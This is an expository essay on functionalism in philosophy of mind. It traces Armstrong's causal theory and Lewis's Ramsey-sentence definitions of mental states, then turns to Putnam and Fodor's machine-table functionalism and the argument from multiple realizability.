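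Armstrong held that any final theory of the mind would have to be reconciled with behaviourism, and he wrote of the "astonishing progress" that behaviourists and Wittgenstein had made. On his view, pain and wincing are still linked in meaning, because the concept of pain is the concept of something that makes people wince. Behaviourists have to give up only the claim that there is nothing more to pain than this link, though doing so slightly weakens their answer to the problem of other minds, since Henry's friend must now infer the ache as the cause of the groan. But he doesn't have to generalise from his own case to know what kind of cause to infer, because he knows that from the meaning of "ache".

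### Brittleness and the behaviourist's dispositions

Armstrong thought that Ryle had misunderstood dispositions. For Ryle, to call a glass brittle is only to say that it would break if struck. Armstrong asked what makes this true of a glass standing untouched on a shelf but not of a steel cup beside it. He answered that the bonding of the glass's molecules makes it true, and concluded that the brittleness *is* that bonding. People at first knew the bonding only as whatever makes glass break so easily, and chemists later described it in its own terms. Unlike an if-then statement, the bonding is a real condition of the glass and can combine with the blow of a stone to cause the breaking.

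If we apply this to the mind, we can keep Ryle's view that believing and wanting are dispositions and still conclude that they are inner states that cause behaviour. In a passage that H. D. Lewis quoted in his Gifford Lectures, Armstrong said that admitting such states "is to contradict the whole programme" of behaviourism, because behaviourists replace other minds with our evidence for them.

Others have disputed Armstrong's theory of dispositions. D. H. Mellor thought that natural properties are dispositions and need no further structure underneath. This would not help Ryle much, since a disposition would still be a real property of the object. Owens (2014) defends a position closer to Ryle's, on which calling something brittle, or someone vain, can give a causal explanation without picking out an internal state with a particular causal role. People could indeed explain a breakage by the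 glass's brittleness long before anyone knew about molecules. But Armstrong mainly needs the claim that two objects cannot differ only in brittleness, which is hard to deny.

### Two steps: the concept and the brain

Armstrong argues for materialism in two steps, each in its own part of his book. In Part Two, which shares its title with Ryle's *The Concept of Mind*, he examines our concepts of the will, perception, belief and other mental states over more than two hundred pages. In Part Three, a single chapter of about a dozen pages, he identifies these states with states of the brain.

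The step in Part Two is about meaning, and a dualist can accept it. On this account, a mental state is just what comes between certain stimuli and certain responses, "whatever it may turn out to be", and in principle that could be a state of an immaterial soul. It takes physiology to show that it is a state of the central nervous system. Armstrong thought this identification was nearly as good a bet as that of the gene with the DNA molecule. Biologists had used "gene" for whatever passes on inherited characteristics before they discovered that DNA does this. If physiologists had found something different, Armstrong's account of the concept could still have been right. He wrote in 1993 that if materialism proved incompatible with the existence of pains and beliefs, he would reluctantly become a dualist. Lewis reached a similar argument independently. Armstrong also accepted, once others raised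 the question, that different physical states might do the causing in different creatures.

Armstrong's definition also suggests an answer to Black. "Ache" can pick out a brain state as a cause of certain behaviour, and this description is as topic-neutral as Smart's talk of likeness. In *Introspection*, a chapter of the 1968 book, Armstrong argued that when we are aware of our own sadness, we learn only that we are in a state that produces, or could produce, certain behaviour. He compared this with feeling something press against the body, when we may know roughly how hard it is pressing but not what it is. Most people would probably say they know more than this about their own toothaches, and the felt quality of pain remains the hardest case for any theory of Armstrong's kind.

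### What mental talk is for

Armstrong later became less sure that he had been analysing concepts. In a preface to the 1993 edition, he wrote that his theory might be partly empirical and that he no longer thought the question so important. Thomasson, in *A Materialist Reconception of the Mind*, traces his uncertainty to his unexamined assumption that mental words always serve to describe something. If they describe neither an immaterial mind nor behaviour, it is natural to conclude that they describe states of the brain. Armstrong complained that Ryle had left dispositions to "hang on the air", with no fact about a person to make the if-then statements true. According to Thomasson, this complaint misses Ryle's central suggestion that mental talk has some function other than describing.

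Thomasson's main example, which comes from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, is a tie salesman called John who stops saying "the tie is green" and says "the tie looks green" instead. He may just be hedging, so that nobody can blame him if a customer takes the tie outside and finds that it is blue. He need not be describing a green impression in his mind or a state of his brain. Armstrong assumed that such words must describe a state, and said that this state would be the acquiring of a belief if the person had no contrary beliefs. But he admitted that we can imagine perceiving something without acquiring a belief, even when no contrary belief prevents it.

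Thomasson adds that people often mention beliefs and desires to justify what someone did. This gives us a reason to keep these words even if neuroscientists learn to predict behaviour better without them. Armstrong strongly opposed replacing mental vocabulary, but it isn't clear why he should have. If "belief" is only a placeholder for a cause that scientists will identify, their name for it should eventually work just as well.

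This is a good defence of Ryle, and it helps to explain why the two sides of the argument about dispositions can seem to be discussing different things. It is less damaging to Armstrong's own theory, because a sentence can have more than one function. A patient who tells the dentist "it aches when I bite" is asking for help, but she is also describing something, and her description may be false. Smart abandoned the idea of the sophisticated wince because he thought such statements were genuine reports. Thomasson doesn't deny this about aches. She develops her alternative only for talk of appearances and warns against assuming that all mental words work alike.

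She also recommends reading Armstrong's formula as a proposal about how we *should* think of mental states given modern science. Critics could not then object that it fails to match our existing concepts. But this reading would undermine the reconciliation with behaviourism, which depends on the claim that ordinary speakers already understand pain partly through what it makes people do.

### Beliefs without behaviour of their own

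Godfrey-Smith argues that the "apt for" formula does not fit beliefs. Suppose that a quiz show offers a million dollars to a contestant who can say whether Baltimore is in Maryland. Someone who believes that it is will probably say yes, but someone else with the same belief may say no because he suspects a trick or thinks that the money would corrupt him. Each answer comes from a combination of beliefs and desires, so the belief about Baltimore is not apt to cause any particular behaviour. Godfrey-Smith concludes that the circularity objection of Chisholm and Geach counts against Armstrong as well as Ryle.

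Armstrong could point out that "apt" allows for interference, just as a brittle glass may survive a blow if it is wrapped in foam. Godfrey-Smith answers that this would help only if each belief had a central tendency for other states to interfere with. Pain plausibly has one, since it tends to make people groan unless something stops them. But believing that Baltimore is in Maryland doesn't make people do anything in particular, even when nothing interferes.

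Godfrey-Smith suggests that Armstrong's examples hid the problem because he concentrated on perception and the will, which lie close to the mind's contact with the outside world. A desire to shut one's eyes leads to characteristic behaviour, but a desire to get to work on time could lead to almost anything, depending on what the person believes, for example about trains. Perception also gave Armstrong trouble, because a baby who sees the difference between a green block and a blue one may do nothing about it. He therefore compared perceiving to acquiring a key, which lets its owner open a door but doesn't make her open it. Godfrey-Smith thinks that Armstrong abandons his analysis here. A state that enables the baby to sort the blocks if it wants to is not thereby apt to cause sorting, and "if it wants to" mentions another mental state.

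Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had described a better model in 1926. He treated action as the joint result of how confident people are of various things and how much they value the possible outcomes. How far a traveller will walk out of his way to ask for directions helps to show how confident he is of the road, but only given the rest of his psychology, including how much he minds walking and how much he wants to arrive. Armstrong moved towards Ramsey in 1973, when he adopted Ramsey's description of beliefs as a map by which we steer. A map does not set a destination, and Godfrey-Smith reads the change as a departure from Armstrong's earlier theory.

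The objection seems decisive against Armstrong's formula, as he worded it, when it is applied to beliefs. But beliefs can still be inner causes, since a cause may have its effect only in combination with other things, as a spark needs fuel to start a fire. The circularity is also less of a problem for Armstrong than for a logical behaviourist, because he never promised to translate mental words into words for behaviour. He still needs a way to define belief and desire together, and Godfrey-Smith grants that Lewis found one in 1972, using an idea from a different paper by Ramsey.

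## Defining mental states by their causal roles: Lewis's argument

Lewis's way of defining belief and desire together grew out of an argument for materialism that he published in 1966, two years before Armstrong's book. Smart had recommended identifying sensations with brain processes because doing so gave a simpler picture of the world. In *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, Lewis said that he did not need to appeal to simplicity. He argued that the meanings of words like "pain", together with a certain hypothesis about physics, imply that experiences are physical states.

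### The combination lock

Lewis's model is a cylindrical combination lock for bicycle chains. We know what "unlocked" means if we know the state's typical cause, which is someone setting the combination, and its typical effect, which is that the lock opens when someone pulls it gently. We can know this without having seen the inside of a lock. Suppose someone takes a lock apart and finds a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, and when they are lined up, a gentle pull opens the lock. The alignment of the slots has the cause and effect that define being unlocked, so Lewis concludes that in these locks the two are the same state.

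The person with the screwdriver identifies being unlocked with the alignment of the discs because of what "unlocked" means, not because the identification is neater. If she agreed about the discs but still wondered whether being unlocked was a further condition that accompanied the alignment, she would not have understood the word.

Lewis thought that words for experiences work in the same way. Each experience has a causal role, which consists of its typical causes and effects, and the experience is whatever state occupies that role. His argument has five steps:

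1. By definition, an experience is the state that occupies a certain causal role. Pain, for example, is roughly the state that bodily damage typically causes and that typically makes people groan.
2. Physics, together with the sciences that build on it, can in principle explain every physical event without mentioning anything non-physical.
3. The typical effects of experiences include physical events, such as groans.
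4. So nothing non-physical has those effects, and nothing non-physical can occupy the role of an experience.
5. So experiences are physical states.

The conclusion leaves open which physical states mental states are. Lewis admitted that scientists were far from showing that neural states occupy the causal roles of mental states, but he thought we had no idea what other physical states could.

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, gave a shorter version of the argument. Mental state M is, by definition, the occupant of causal role R. Neural state N is the occupant of causal role R, according to physiology. Therefore M is N. This version doesn't need the general hypothesis about physics, because physiologists would establish the second premise by finding the neural state. They had not yet found it, so Lewis still needed the longer argument as a reason to expect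 that they would.

### What Lewis kept from behaviourism

Lewis described his first premise as "behaviorist in origin". He thought behaviourists had discovered that the links between an experience and its usual causes and effects "contain a component of analytic necessity". He said he inherited the many examples of such links that they had collected, although he explained them differently. He then made three changes, each addressing a problem that behaviourists could not solve.

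The first change is to treat experiences as real causes, so that an ache can wake Henry. For Lewis, part of the meaning of "ache" is that aches have effects.

The second change lets the definition of one experience mention others. Definitions can then account for introspection and for the way belief depends on desire. An ache typically makes its owner aware of it, and Lewis counted this awareness among the effects that define the ache. A behaviourist could include the awareness only if he had a separate behavioural definition of it. The pain of a super-super-spartan, who shows no sign of it, can still have many of its usual effects on his thoughts.

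The third change is to define an experience only by its *typical* causes and effects. This is how the lifelong paralytic can be in pain. A lock whose slots are in line is unlocked even if a rusted hinge keeps it from opening, because that is the state that ordinarily opens locks. Similarly, the paralytic can be in the state that makes other people groan. This explanation works only if the state is something more than its effects, so that it can be present without them. A behaviourist holds that there is nothing more, so he needs a definition that covers every case.

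Lewis did not claim to have proved his first premise, but defended it on the grounds that it keeps what is true in behaviourism and avoids behaviourism's difficulties. This should appeal to people who already think that pain and groaning are linked by meaning, but it gives others little reason to accept the premise. Lewis himself never gave up the link, and in *Reduction of Mind* (1994) he quoted Armstrong's remark that any true theory of mind has "a debt to pay, and a peace to be made, with behaviourism".

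### The detective's story

Lewis had allowed mental states to be defined through one another, but he still had to show that such definitions are informative. If we explain pain by mentioning desire, and desire by mentioning pain, it may seem that someone who understood neither word could not learn either from these definitions.

In the 1972 paper, he answers with a story in which a detective gathers everyone in the drawing room of a country house and explains the death of Mr Body. In the detective's long account, X, Y and Z conspired to murder Body. X had been Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda. On Tuesday night Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and X fired three shots into the study just as the bomb went off.

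The listeners have never heard the names "X", "Y" and "Z" used in this way, and the detective doesn't explain them. But they can follow him because they understand all his other words. They learn that X is the one who gave Z the pipe, and that Z is the one who got it from X. These descriptions refer to each other, but they aren't circular, because they also mention the attic, the bomb and the gold fields. If the listeners later find out that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum.

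The detective could have begun with "There are three people such that..." and told the same story about the first, the second and the third, and this would have explained the death equally well. This version replaces the new names with "there are some things that". It is called the Ramsey sentence of the original, after Frank Ramsey, who proposed treating scientific theories this way.

Lewis had already worked out the method for science in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). For example, physiologists might name several hormones by saying which cells secrete them and which chemical reactions they regulate, without knowing what they are made of. Biochemists could later find the substances that fit these descriptions and so learn the hormones' formulas. Lewis required only that the definitions use old words, which people understood before the theory was introduced, even if those words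 don't report observations.

### A toy theory of pain

Lewis applies the method to the mind by treating common-sense psychology as a theory and mental words as its new terms. The theory consists of platitudes, statements about the mind that everyone knows, and that everyone knows everyone else knows. Most describe what typically happens when someone in a certain combination of mental states receives certain stimuli. Others are simpler, such as "toothache is a kind of pain".

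The full theory would be enormous, but a toy theory with three mental terms is enough to show how the method works. The terms are "pain", "the desire for relief" and "the belief that one is injured", or *p*, *d* and *b* for short. The theory has six platitudes:

1. Damage to the skin typically causes *p*.
2. *p* typically causes wincing.
3. *p* typically causes *d*.
4. *p* typically causes *b*.
5. Blood on the arm, in front of open eyes, typically causes *b*.
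6. *d* and *b* together typically cause the person to hold the damaged part still.

We join the six with "and" to make one long sentence, T[*p*, *d*, *b*]. Lewis writes such a sentence as T[t], where t stands for the whole list of new terms.

Next, we replace the mental terms with variables. In the result, T[*x*, *y*, *z*], skin damage typically causes *x*, *x* typically causes wincing, and so on. This is not yet true or false, because we have not said what *x*, *y* and *z* are. If it is true of three states, taken in order, those states *realize* the theory, as Plum, Peacock and Mustard realize the detective's theory.

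The Ramsey sentence says that some states do realize it:

∃*x* ∃*y* ∃*z* T[*x*, *y*, *z*]

The symbol ∃ means "there is", so the sentence reads "there are states *x*, *y* and *z* such that skin damage typically causes *x*", and so on. Lewis shortens this to ∃x T[x], where x stands for the whole list of variables. The Ramsey sentence and the original theory have the same consequences about skin, blood and wincing.

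Finally, we define the three terms at once, as names for the members of the only trio of states that realizes the theory. Lewis writes this as t = ιx T[x], where ι means "the one and only". For pain alone, the definition is:

pain = the *x* such that ∃*y* ∃*z* ∀*u* ∀*v* ∀*w* (T[*u*, *v*, *w*] ↔ (*u* = *x* & *v* = *y* & *w* = *z*))

The symbol ∀ means "for all", and ↔ means "if and only if". The part in brackets ensures that *x*, *y* and *z* fit the theory and that no other trio does. In words, pain is the first state in the only trio that meets these conditions: skin damage typically causes the first state; the first typically causes wincing and the other two states; blood in front of open eyes typically causes the third; and the second and third together typically cause the person to hold the damaged part still.

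This definition contains words for skin, blood, eyes and movements, words for causing, and some logic, but not "pain", "desire" or "belief". When a behaviourist replaced "desire" in his definition of belief with its own definition, the word "belief" reappeared. Lewis avoids this circularity by replacing "desire" with "a state that...". He still makes pain depend on other states for some of its effects, but he describes those states only by their places in the pattern. So the objection of Chisholm and Geach doesn't apply to his definition. Behaviourists could not simply borrow his solution, because it requires that there really are states that cause the behaviour.

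Block (1996), in *What is Functionalism?*, gets the same result with an even smaller theory, which he calls moronic. In this theory, sitting on a tack causes pain, and pain causes anxiety and saying "ouch". According to Block, such definitions describe the mind as a structure "tacked down to reality only at the inputs and outputs".

The definition needs the fifth platitude in the toy theory to distinguish *y* from *z*. Without it, any three states that fitted the theory would still fit with the second and third swapped, so there would be no *only* trio and nothing to make one state the desire and the other the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a sample theory with this fault, in which pain produces three further states and nothing distinguishes them. The example, which the entry itself calls simplistic, shows that a definition of this kind needs enough detail to distinguish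 each state from the others.

Suppose that physiologists now find three neural states, N1, N2 and N3, that realize the theory. They must also establish that nothing else realizes it, though they may already have done so if they know enough about what causes wincing. It then follows that pain is N1, just as it followed that X was Plum.

People can have any number of beliefs, so the full theory could not have a separate letter for each one. Lewis suggested that belief is a single state that relates people to what they believe, much as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers.

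The definitions also help with Ryle's question about how mental states explain behaviour. Suppose we say that Henry held his arm still because he wanted relief and believed he was injured. We have mentioned only two facts about Henry, but if Lewis is right about the meanings of the words, these facts imply general laws. Henry can be in either state only if something occupies its role, and whatever occupies the role must typically have the right causes and effects. The explanation therefore names inner causes, as Armstrong wanted, and also implies the kind of regularity that Ryle thought such explanations were about.

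### Stimuli and movements

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block points out that Lewis's method removes mental words from the definitions but leaves the words for inputs and outputs. If those words have mental meanings, the definitions are circular again. Wincing and skin damage are easy to describe without mental words. The toy theory uses "blood in front of open eyes" because "seeing blood" would already be mental.

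Colour sensations are harder to define without circularity. We might define the sensation of red as the state that red things typically cause in people with their eyes open, but this is circular if "red" means "apt to cause sensations of red". In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis proposed treating colour words as further terms of the theory. We could then define red and the sensation of red together, just as we defined pain and desire, as a pair in which the first typically causes the second.

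Descriptions of behaviour cause trouble because they usually describe actions. If we say that a footballer kicked the ball to her team-mate, we imply something about what she wanted and believed, and about the social arrangements that make people into teams. We could instead describe the angle of her knee and the speed of her foot, but ordinary people don't know such things, and the description would not fit a creature with a different body. Lewis preferred a third kind of description, in which her foot moved in such a way that, if she had been on flat ground in normal gravity, with a ball in front of her and another body some way off, the ball would have come within that body's reach. This could equally be true of a mindless machine or a space alien. Ordinary people would never put it like that, but Lewis thought they could recognise it as correct.

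This works well for kicking, but it would be much harder to do for insulting someone or making a promise, which people can do with almost any movements or noises. Many platitudes about anger and loyalty involve such actions. Lewis would have to define many of these actions together with the mental states behind them, and he admitted that he didn't know how such definitions would work.

### Are the platitudes true by meaning?

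Lewis's theory is a form of analytic functionalism. It takes the roles of mental states from common knowledge about the mind and holds that these roles give mental words their meanings. The first premise of Lewis's argument depends on this claim about meaning. If what everyone knows about pain were true but didn't give the word "pain" its meaning, physiologists might still find that a neural state occupies the role, but it wouldn't follow that this state is pain.

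Most people could not write out the theory that supposedly gives their words meaning. Lewis later compared the theory to grammar, which people follow without being able to state the rules. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* quotes a letter in which Lewis says it would be enough if an ordinary person could recognise the principles as "something he believed all along" once somebody explained them. On this view, the platitudes, despite their name, need not be things people would actually say.

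It is harder to say which beliefs about the mind belong in the theory. According to *Platitudes and Metaphysics*, philosophers who use this method disagree about what a platitude is. On the broadest view, every sentence we accept about beliefs is a platitude about belief, which would put all sorts of passing errors into the meaning of "belief". On the narrowest view, a platitude is something a person has to accept to understand the word. That may leave almost nothing, since it isn't clear what anyone has to accept to understand even a word like "cat".

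Lewis's claim falls between these extremes. He holds that it is true by meaning that either there are no such things as pains, beliefs and the rest, or most of the platitudes about them are true. He doesn't say that any single platitude is true by meaning, so someone could deny that pain causes wincing without contradicting herself.

In support, Lewis borrowed a story from Wilfrid Sellars about ancestors who spoke only of outward things and behaviour, until a genius invented mental states as a theory to explain why people behave as they do. Lewis knew this never happened, but he called the story a good myth if our mental words mean what they would have meant had it been true. He said he had not tested whether they do, but he offered one piece of evidence. The myth would explain why there is "a strong odor of analyticity" about the platitudes and why many philosophers have found behaviourism,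 or a diluted version of it, at least plausible.

This isn't much evidence, as Lewis seems to have recognised. Beliefs that everyone shares and nobody questions may seem true by virtue of their meaning whether or not they are. The either-or claim also has an odd consequence for sensations. If a man with a raging toothache were told that scientists had found common-sense psychology to be badly wrong, and that nothing in anyone occupies the role of pain, he would surely conclude that we had been wrong *about* pain, not that his tooth didn't hurt. The claim is easier to accept for belief and desire, since it is hard to say what would be left of a belief without any of the effects beliefs are supposed to have. So the first premise looks more secure for beliefs than for pains, although Lewis's 1966 argument was about experiences.

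The platitudes also change over time. The *Stanford Encyclopedia*'s entry mentions ideas from Freud, and since-discredited theories about the causes of autism, that once seemed to be common sense. If common sense gives mental words their meanings, it seems that their meanings must change too. Lewis considered a similar problem about scientific terms in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*. He could say that a word like "electron" changes its meaning slightly with each revision of the theory, although nobody notices. Or he could say that it keeps the meaning it had when physicists introduced it, in which case a historian of physics may know more than a physicist about what "electron" means. He thought either view was defensible despite its drawbacks, and did not choose between them. The second view is not available in this form for mental words, since nobody introduced them. That leaves gradual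 change, which is easier to accept if the definition requires only that most of the platitudes be true.

### Theories that almost fit

Some of the platitudes are probably false. If the definition required all of them to be true, a single error would mean that nobody had ever been in pain.

Lewis first considers a mistake by the detective, who says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37. Strictly speaking, the story is then true of nobody. But it is nearly true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and it would be silly to say that "Y" names no one. Lewis calls such a trio a near-realization. The names should go to the trio that fits the story best, provided that it fits well enough and no other trio fits equally well.

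For common-sense psychology, Lewis suggests building the allowance for error into the theory. We state that most of the platitudes are true, instead of joining them all with "and". If "most" means at least five of the six in the toy theory, we write out the six possible sets of five platitudes, joining the platitudes within each set with "and" and the sets with "or". The theory can then be true even if one platitude is false.

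But the toy theory shows that this isn't enough. Suppose we swap the desire and the belief in the trio of states that fits all six platitudes. The swapped trio fails only the fifth, because blood in front of the eyes doesn't typically cause a desire for relief from pain. Under the five-out-of-six rule both trios realize the theory, so it has no unique realization and "pain" names nothing. The theory therefore needs a rule that only the closest fit counts. In the full theory a swap like this would break a great many platitudes, so the danger is smaller, but allowing some platitudes to fail still lets in more competing candidates.

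In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis accepted that there is no sharp line between fitting well enough and not fitting. He compared this to the case of "dephlogisticated air", the name some eighteenth-century chemists gave to what we call oxygen. They thought burning things released a substance called phlogiston, and that this gas contained none. There is no phlogiston, so Lewis thought it indeterminate whether their phrase referred to oxygen or to nothing. He was confident that mental words were in a much better position, and he did not believe the "scare stories" in which science shows that there are no beliefs.

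Lewis needs the allowance for error to defend materialism about experience. Stoljar, in *Lewis on Materialism and Experience*, lists eight common-sense principles about experience that appear in Lewis's writings. One says that people who have an experience thereby know exactly what it is. If experiences are neural states, this must be false, because people have had toothaches for thousands of years without knowing anything about neurons. Lewis answered that experiences satisfy most of the principles but not quite all. A dualist could reply that he has rejected the most important one. Counting platitudes won't settle this, because some are more important than others, and *Platitudes and Metaphysics* concedes that weighing them is "more of an art than a science".

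A theory may also fit two different sets of entities. In his early papers, Lewis held that the terms of such a theory name nothing. "The moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons, just as "the moon of Venus" names nothing because Venus has none. He argued that choosing one of the candidates would be arbitrary, and that scientists may reasonably hope a good theory fits only one set.

This seems too strict for the mind. A pattern of activity in one part of the brain might have nearly the same typical causes and effects as a larger pattern that includes it. If both fitted the pain role equally well, we would hardly conclude that nobody is ever in pain. Lewis came to agree. By 1994 he thought it better, at least sometimes, to say that the word refers ambiguously to both. Raatikainen, in *Troubles with the Canberra Plan*, notes that many philosophers who use Lewis's method refer only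 to the early papers and show no sign of having noticed the change. (The "Canberra Plan" is a nickname for the general programme of collecting platitudes about a subject and then looking for whatever fits them.)

Raatikainen also discusses a more technical worry, the Newman objection. If any collection of things can count as a property, a Ramsey sentence may be almost trivially true, since some collection will have the right structure as long as there are enough things in the world. Lewis later required that the candidates be natural properties, meaning ones that mark real similarities between things. The objection is most serious for someone who tries to define every word this way and has no old words left. The toy theory keeps "causes" as an old word with its ordinary meaning, so a collection of states has to make people wince to qualify as pain, and having the right structure isn't enough.

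### Souls and the second premise

Defining pain by its causal role leaves open whether the state that occupies the role is physical. Lewis remarked in 1966 that people who talk about experiences might take them to be neural states, "pulsations of ectoplasm", or simply experiences and nothing else. Block makes the same point about machines. A description of how a machine's states lead to one another doesn't rule out an immaterial soul that operates it, as long as the soul follows the rules. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis imagined a "spook-infested world". Even there, physical states might occupy the roles in us, if not in the spooks. If non-physical states occupied them instead, someone who knew enough parapsychology could identify pain with one of those states by the same form of argument. The second premise of Lewis's argument therefore has to rule out non-physical occupants, because the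 first doesn't.

The first premise excludes two kinds of dualism. Epiphenomenalists hold that experiences are non-physical by-products of the brain that have no effect on anything physical. Parallelists hold that experiences and physical events occur side by side without affecting each other. According to Lewis, both views contradict themselves, because something that never makes anyone groan could not be a pain.

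The second premise, about physics, is a working hypothesis of science that Lewis doesn't claim to prove. It allows non-physical things to exist as long as they have no physical effects. Someone who believes that non-physical aches make people groan will therefore reject it. The argument assumes the point at issue against her, and Lewis did not really pretend otherwise. He called her view "the dualism of the common man" and considered it "a worthy opponent" because it risks refutation by experiment, but he expected the progress of physical explanation to make it incredible eventually. *Platitudes and Metaphysics* makes a related point about the whole method. Dualists believe in states that materialists don't, and it is hard to see how studying the concept of belief could show which of them is right.

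Lewis mainly wanted to deny dualists a fallback position. They could accept physics and still say that experiences are non-physical but have no physical effects, and no experiment could refute them. Lewis replied that such things may well exist, but that without physical effects they can't be what we call experiences, so nobody has any motive for believing in them. A dualist could answer that a law of nature ties each experience to a brain state, so that the experience is as good a cause of a groan as the brain state is. But such a law wouldn't make the experience a cause, just as a "power on" light that is always lit when a motor runs doesn't make the motor run.

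This reply works if the first premise is true, but an epiphenomenalist has little reason to accept that premise about pain. He will say that by "pain" he means the state that hurts, and that whether the hurting causes anything is a further question. Like the man with the toothache, he doesn't *seem* to contradict himself.

A complete explanation of a groan also need not list all its causes. Suppose that a brain state and a non-physical ache each cause the groan, and that either would have been enough. We could then explain the groan in physical terms without mentioning the ache, but the ache would still be one of its causes. Lewis replied to the epiphenomenalist partly that epiphenomenalism would at best give us non-physical experiences alongside the physical ones, and he could say the same here. But the role of pain would then have two occupants. Under his 1972 rule "pain" would name neither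 of them, and under his later rule it might refer ambiguously to both. To conclude that pain is simply the brain state, Lewis would need a reason not to believe in the ache. The obvious reason is that we don't need it to explain the groan, but that is an appeal to economy, which he had hoped to avoid.

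## Machine states and different physical bases: Putnam and Fodor

Armstrong and Lewis arrived at functionalism by asking what ordinary mental words mean, and they used it to argue that mental states are brain states. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor arrived at it by thinking about computers and experimental psychology, and they concluded that types of mental state are not types of brain state.

### A drinks machine with two states

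A machine table is a set of instructions for a machine with a finite number of internal states. For every combination of state and input, it gives the output the machine will produce and the state it will enter next. The idea comes from Alan Turing, whose imaginary computers read and print symbols on a tape, but it applies equally to a machine that sells drinks.

The example comes from Fodor (1981), in *The Mind-Body Problem*, an article for *Scientific American*. Fodor describes two machines that sell drinks for ten cents. One takes only dimes (ten-cent coins) and has a single state, in which it releases a drink whenever it gets a dime. The other also takes nickels, which are worth five cents, so it has to work differently once a customer has paid half the price. It has two states, S1 and S2:

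| Input | In S1 | In S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | No output; go to S2 | Release a drink; go to S1 |
| Dime | Release a drink; stay in S1 | Release a drink and a nickel; go to S1 |

Suppose the machine is in S1 and a customer puts in a nickel. Nothing comes out, but the machine moves to S2. If she then puts in a dime, she gets a drink and a nickel in change, and the machine returns to S1. If she had put in the dime first, she would have got only the drink. So the machine's response to a dime depends on its present state, and no single pairing of input with output can describe it.

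Fodor grants that S1 and S2 are dispositions of a sort, since the table defines them by if-then statements. But they aren't dispositions to behave, because part of being in S1 is being ready to enter S2 on receiving a nickel, and entering S2 is not an output. We can't fully define S1 without mentioning S2, or S2 without mentioning S1. This isn't circular, for the same reason that Lewis's definitions aren't. As a rough illustration of how this might apply to minds, Block suggests thinking of S1 as wanting the full price and S2 as wanting half of it, though he adds that no functionalist believes drinks machines want anything.

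A behaviourist could reply that we can tell S1 from S2 by what the customer gets over whole sequences of coins. That is true of this machine, but suppose we add a third state, S3, in which the machine responds to coins exactly as it does in S1, and have the machine switch between S1 and S3 each time it sells a drink for a single dime. No sequence of coins would reveal which of the two it was in, yet they are different states with different places in the table. In *What Psychological States are Not*, Block and Fodor (1972) counted it as an advantage that machine tables allow for mental states that differ without any difference in behaviour.

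The table also does not specify what the machine is made of. It could be built from wheels and levers or from electronic circuits. Fodor adds that even ectoplasm would do, if it existed and its states had the right causes and effects.

### Putnam's hypothesis about pain

Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States*, which first appeared in 1967 as "Psychological Predicates", proposed that pain is "a functional state of a whole organism". His model was a probabilistic automaton, a machine whose table gives the *probability* of each output and each next state. Sensory inputs take the place of coins, and movements take the place of drinks. The hypothesis has four clauses:

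1. Every organism that can feel pain is a probabilistic automaton.
2. Every such organism has a functional organization of a certain kind, meaning that some table of that kind is true of it.
3. No such organism divides into parts that each have an organization of that kind.
4. For each organization of that kind, there is a set of sensory inputs such that the organism is in pain when, and only when, it is receiving some of them.

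Putnam admitted that the first clause is empty, because everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. The third keeps a swarm of bees from counting as a single being that feels pain. Most of the account's content is therefore in the second and fourth clauses, which Putnam could specify only roughly. The organism must have something like a ranking of outcomes, an ability to learn from experience, and sense organs that normally signal damage or danger. The inputs that constitute pain come from those organs, and the organism ranks them very low.

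Strictly speaking, to be in pain on this view is to be a suitably organized creature receiving certain inputs, not to be in one of the states in its table. The simpler version that Block and Fodor later criticized identifies each type of mental state with one state in the table.

Putnam offered his account of pain as an empirical hypothesis, not an analysis of the word "pain". He compared it to the discovery that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy, which people could not have learned by reflecting on what "temperature" means. Lewis had made the role part of the meaning of "pain" and left scientists to discover which brain state occupies it, whereas Putnam thought scientists would discover the role itself.

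Putnam used this to answer an argument for behaviourism. We decide whether an animal is in pain by watching it, usually without knowing anything about its brain, which may suggest that pain is a disposition to behave. Putnam replied that people also judge whether a stove is hot without measuring the energy of its molecules. We may learn about our concept of something from how we recognize it, but very little about what the thing is.

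Putnam's main complaint against behaviourists was that they could specify the disposition they identified with pain only as a disposition to behave as if one were in pain. He also described two animals with cut motor nerves, so that neither can do anything. If one has also lost its pain fibres, only the other feels pain, although their actual and potential behaviour is the same. Unlike Lewis's case of the lifelong paralytic, this could really happen. A behaviourist might reply that the animals would behave differently if a surgeon repaired their motor nerves, but he would then be defining pain partly by what happens when someone alters the animal's insides.

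Putnam objected that the identity theory requires too much physical similarity between different creatures' brains. An identity theorist has to find a physical-chemical state that every creature in pain has, including mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials that feel pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could have. Putnam thought such a state was possible, since octopuses and mammals evolved very similar eyes from different kinds of cells, and their brains might have converged too. But the identity theorist has to find such a state for every kind of mental state. If hunger, say, has a different physical basis in an octopus and a mammal, the theory fails.

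Putnam thought functionalism was more plausible because thirsty animals are more likely to share a functional organization than a chemistry. We wouldn't call an animal thirsty unless it tended to look for drink and stopped once it had drunk enough, so the animals we count as thirsty will at least seem to share a rough functional organization. Their similar behaviour is much weaker evidence of similar chemistry. Behaviour therefore still matters to Putnam, but as evidence of organization and not as part of what "thirsty" means.

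### The argument from multiple realizability

Philosophers call this the argument from multiple realizability. We can set it out as follows:

1. If a type of mental state is identical with a type of brain state, then every creature in the mental state is in that brain state.
2. At least one type of mental state occurs, or could occur, in creatures that have no suitable type of brain state in common.
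3. So at least one type of mental state is not a type of brain state.
4. The identity theory holds that every type of mental state is a type of brain state.
5. So the identity theory is false.

The first premise follows from the nature of identity, since nothing can be in a state without being in that very state. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, which philosophers have supported with three kinds of example.

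We can study only one of the three, the octopus. Putnam wrote that octopuses "certainly feel pain", and their brains are very different from ours. Fodor imagined Martians made of silicon and asked why a philosopher should deny that they could be in pain, provided that the silicon had the right organization. Block and Fodor thought that for any link between a mental state and a brain state, someone could probably build a machine that had the mental state without the brain state.

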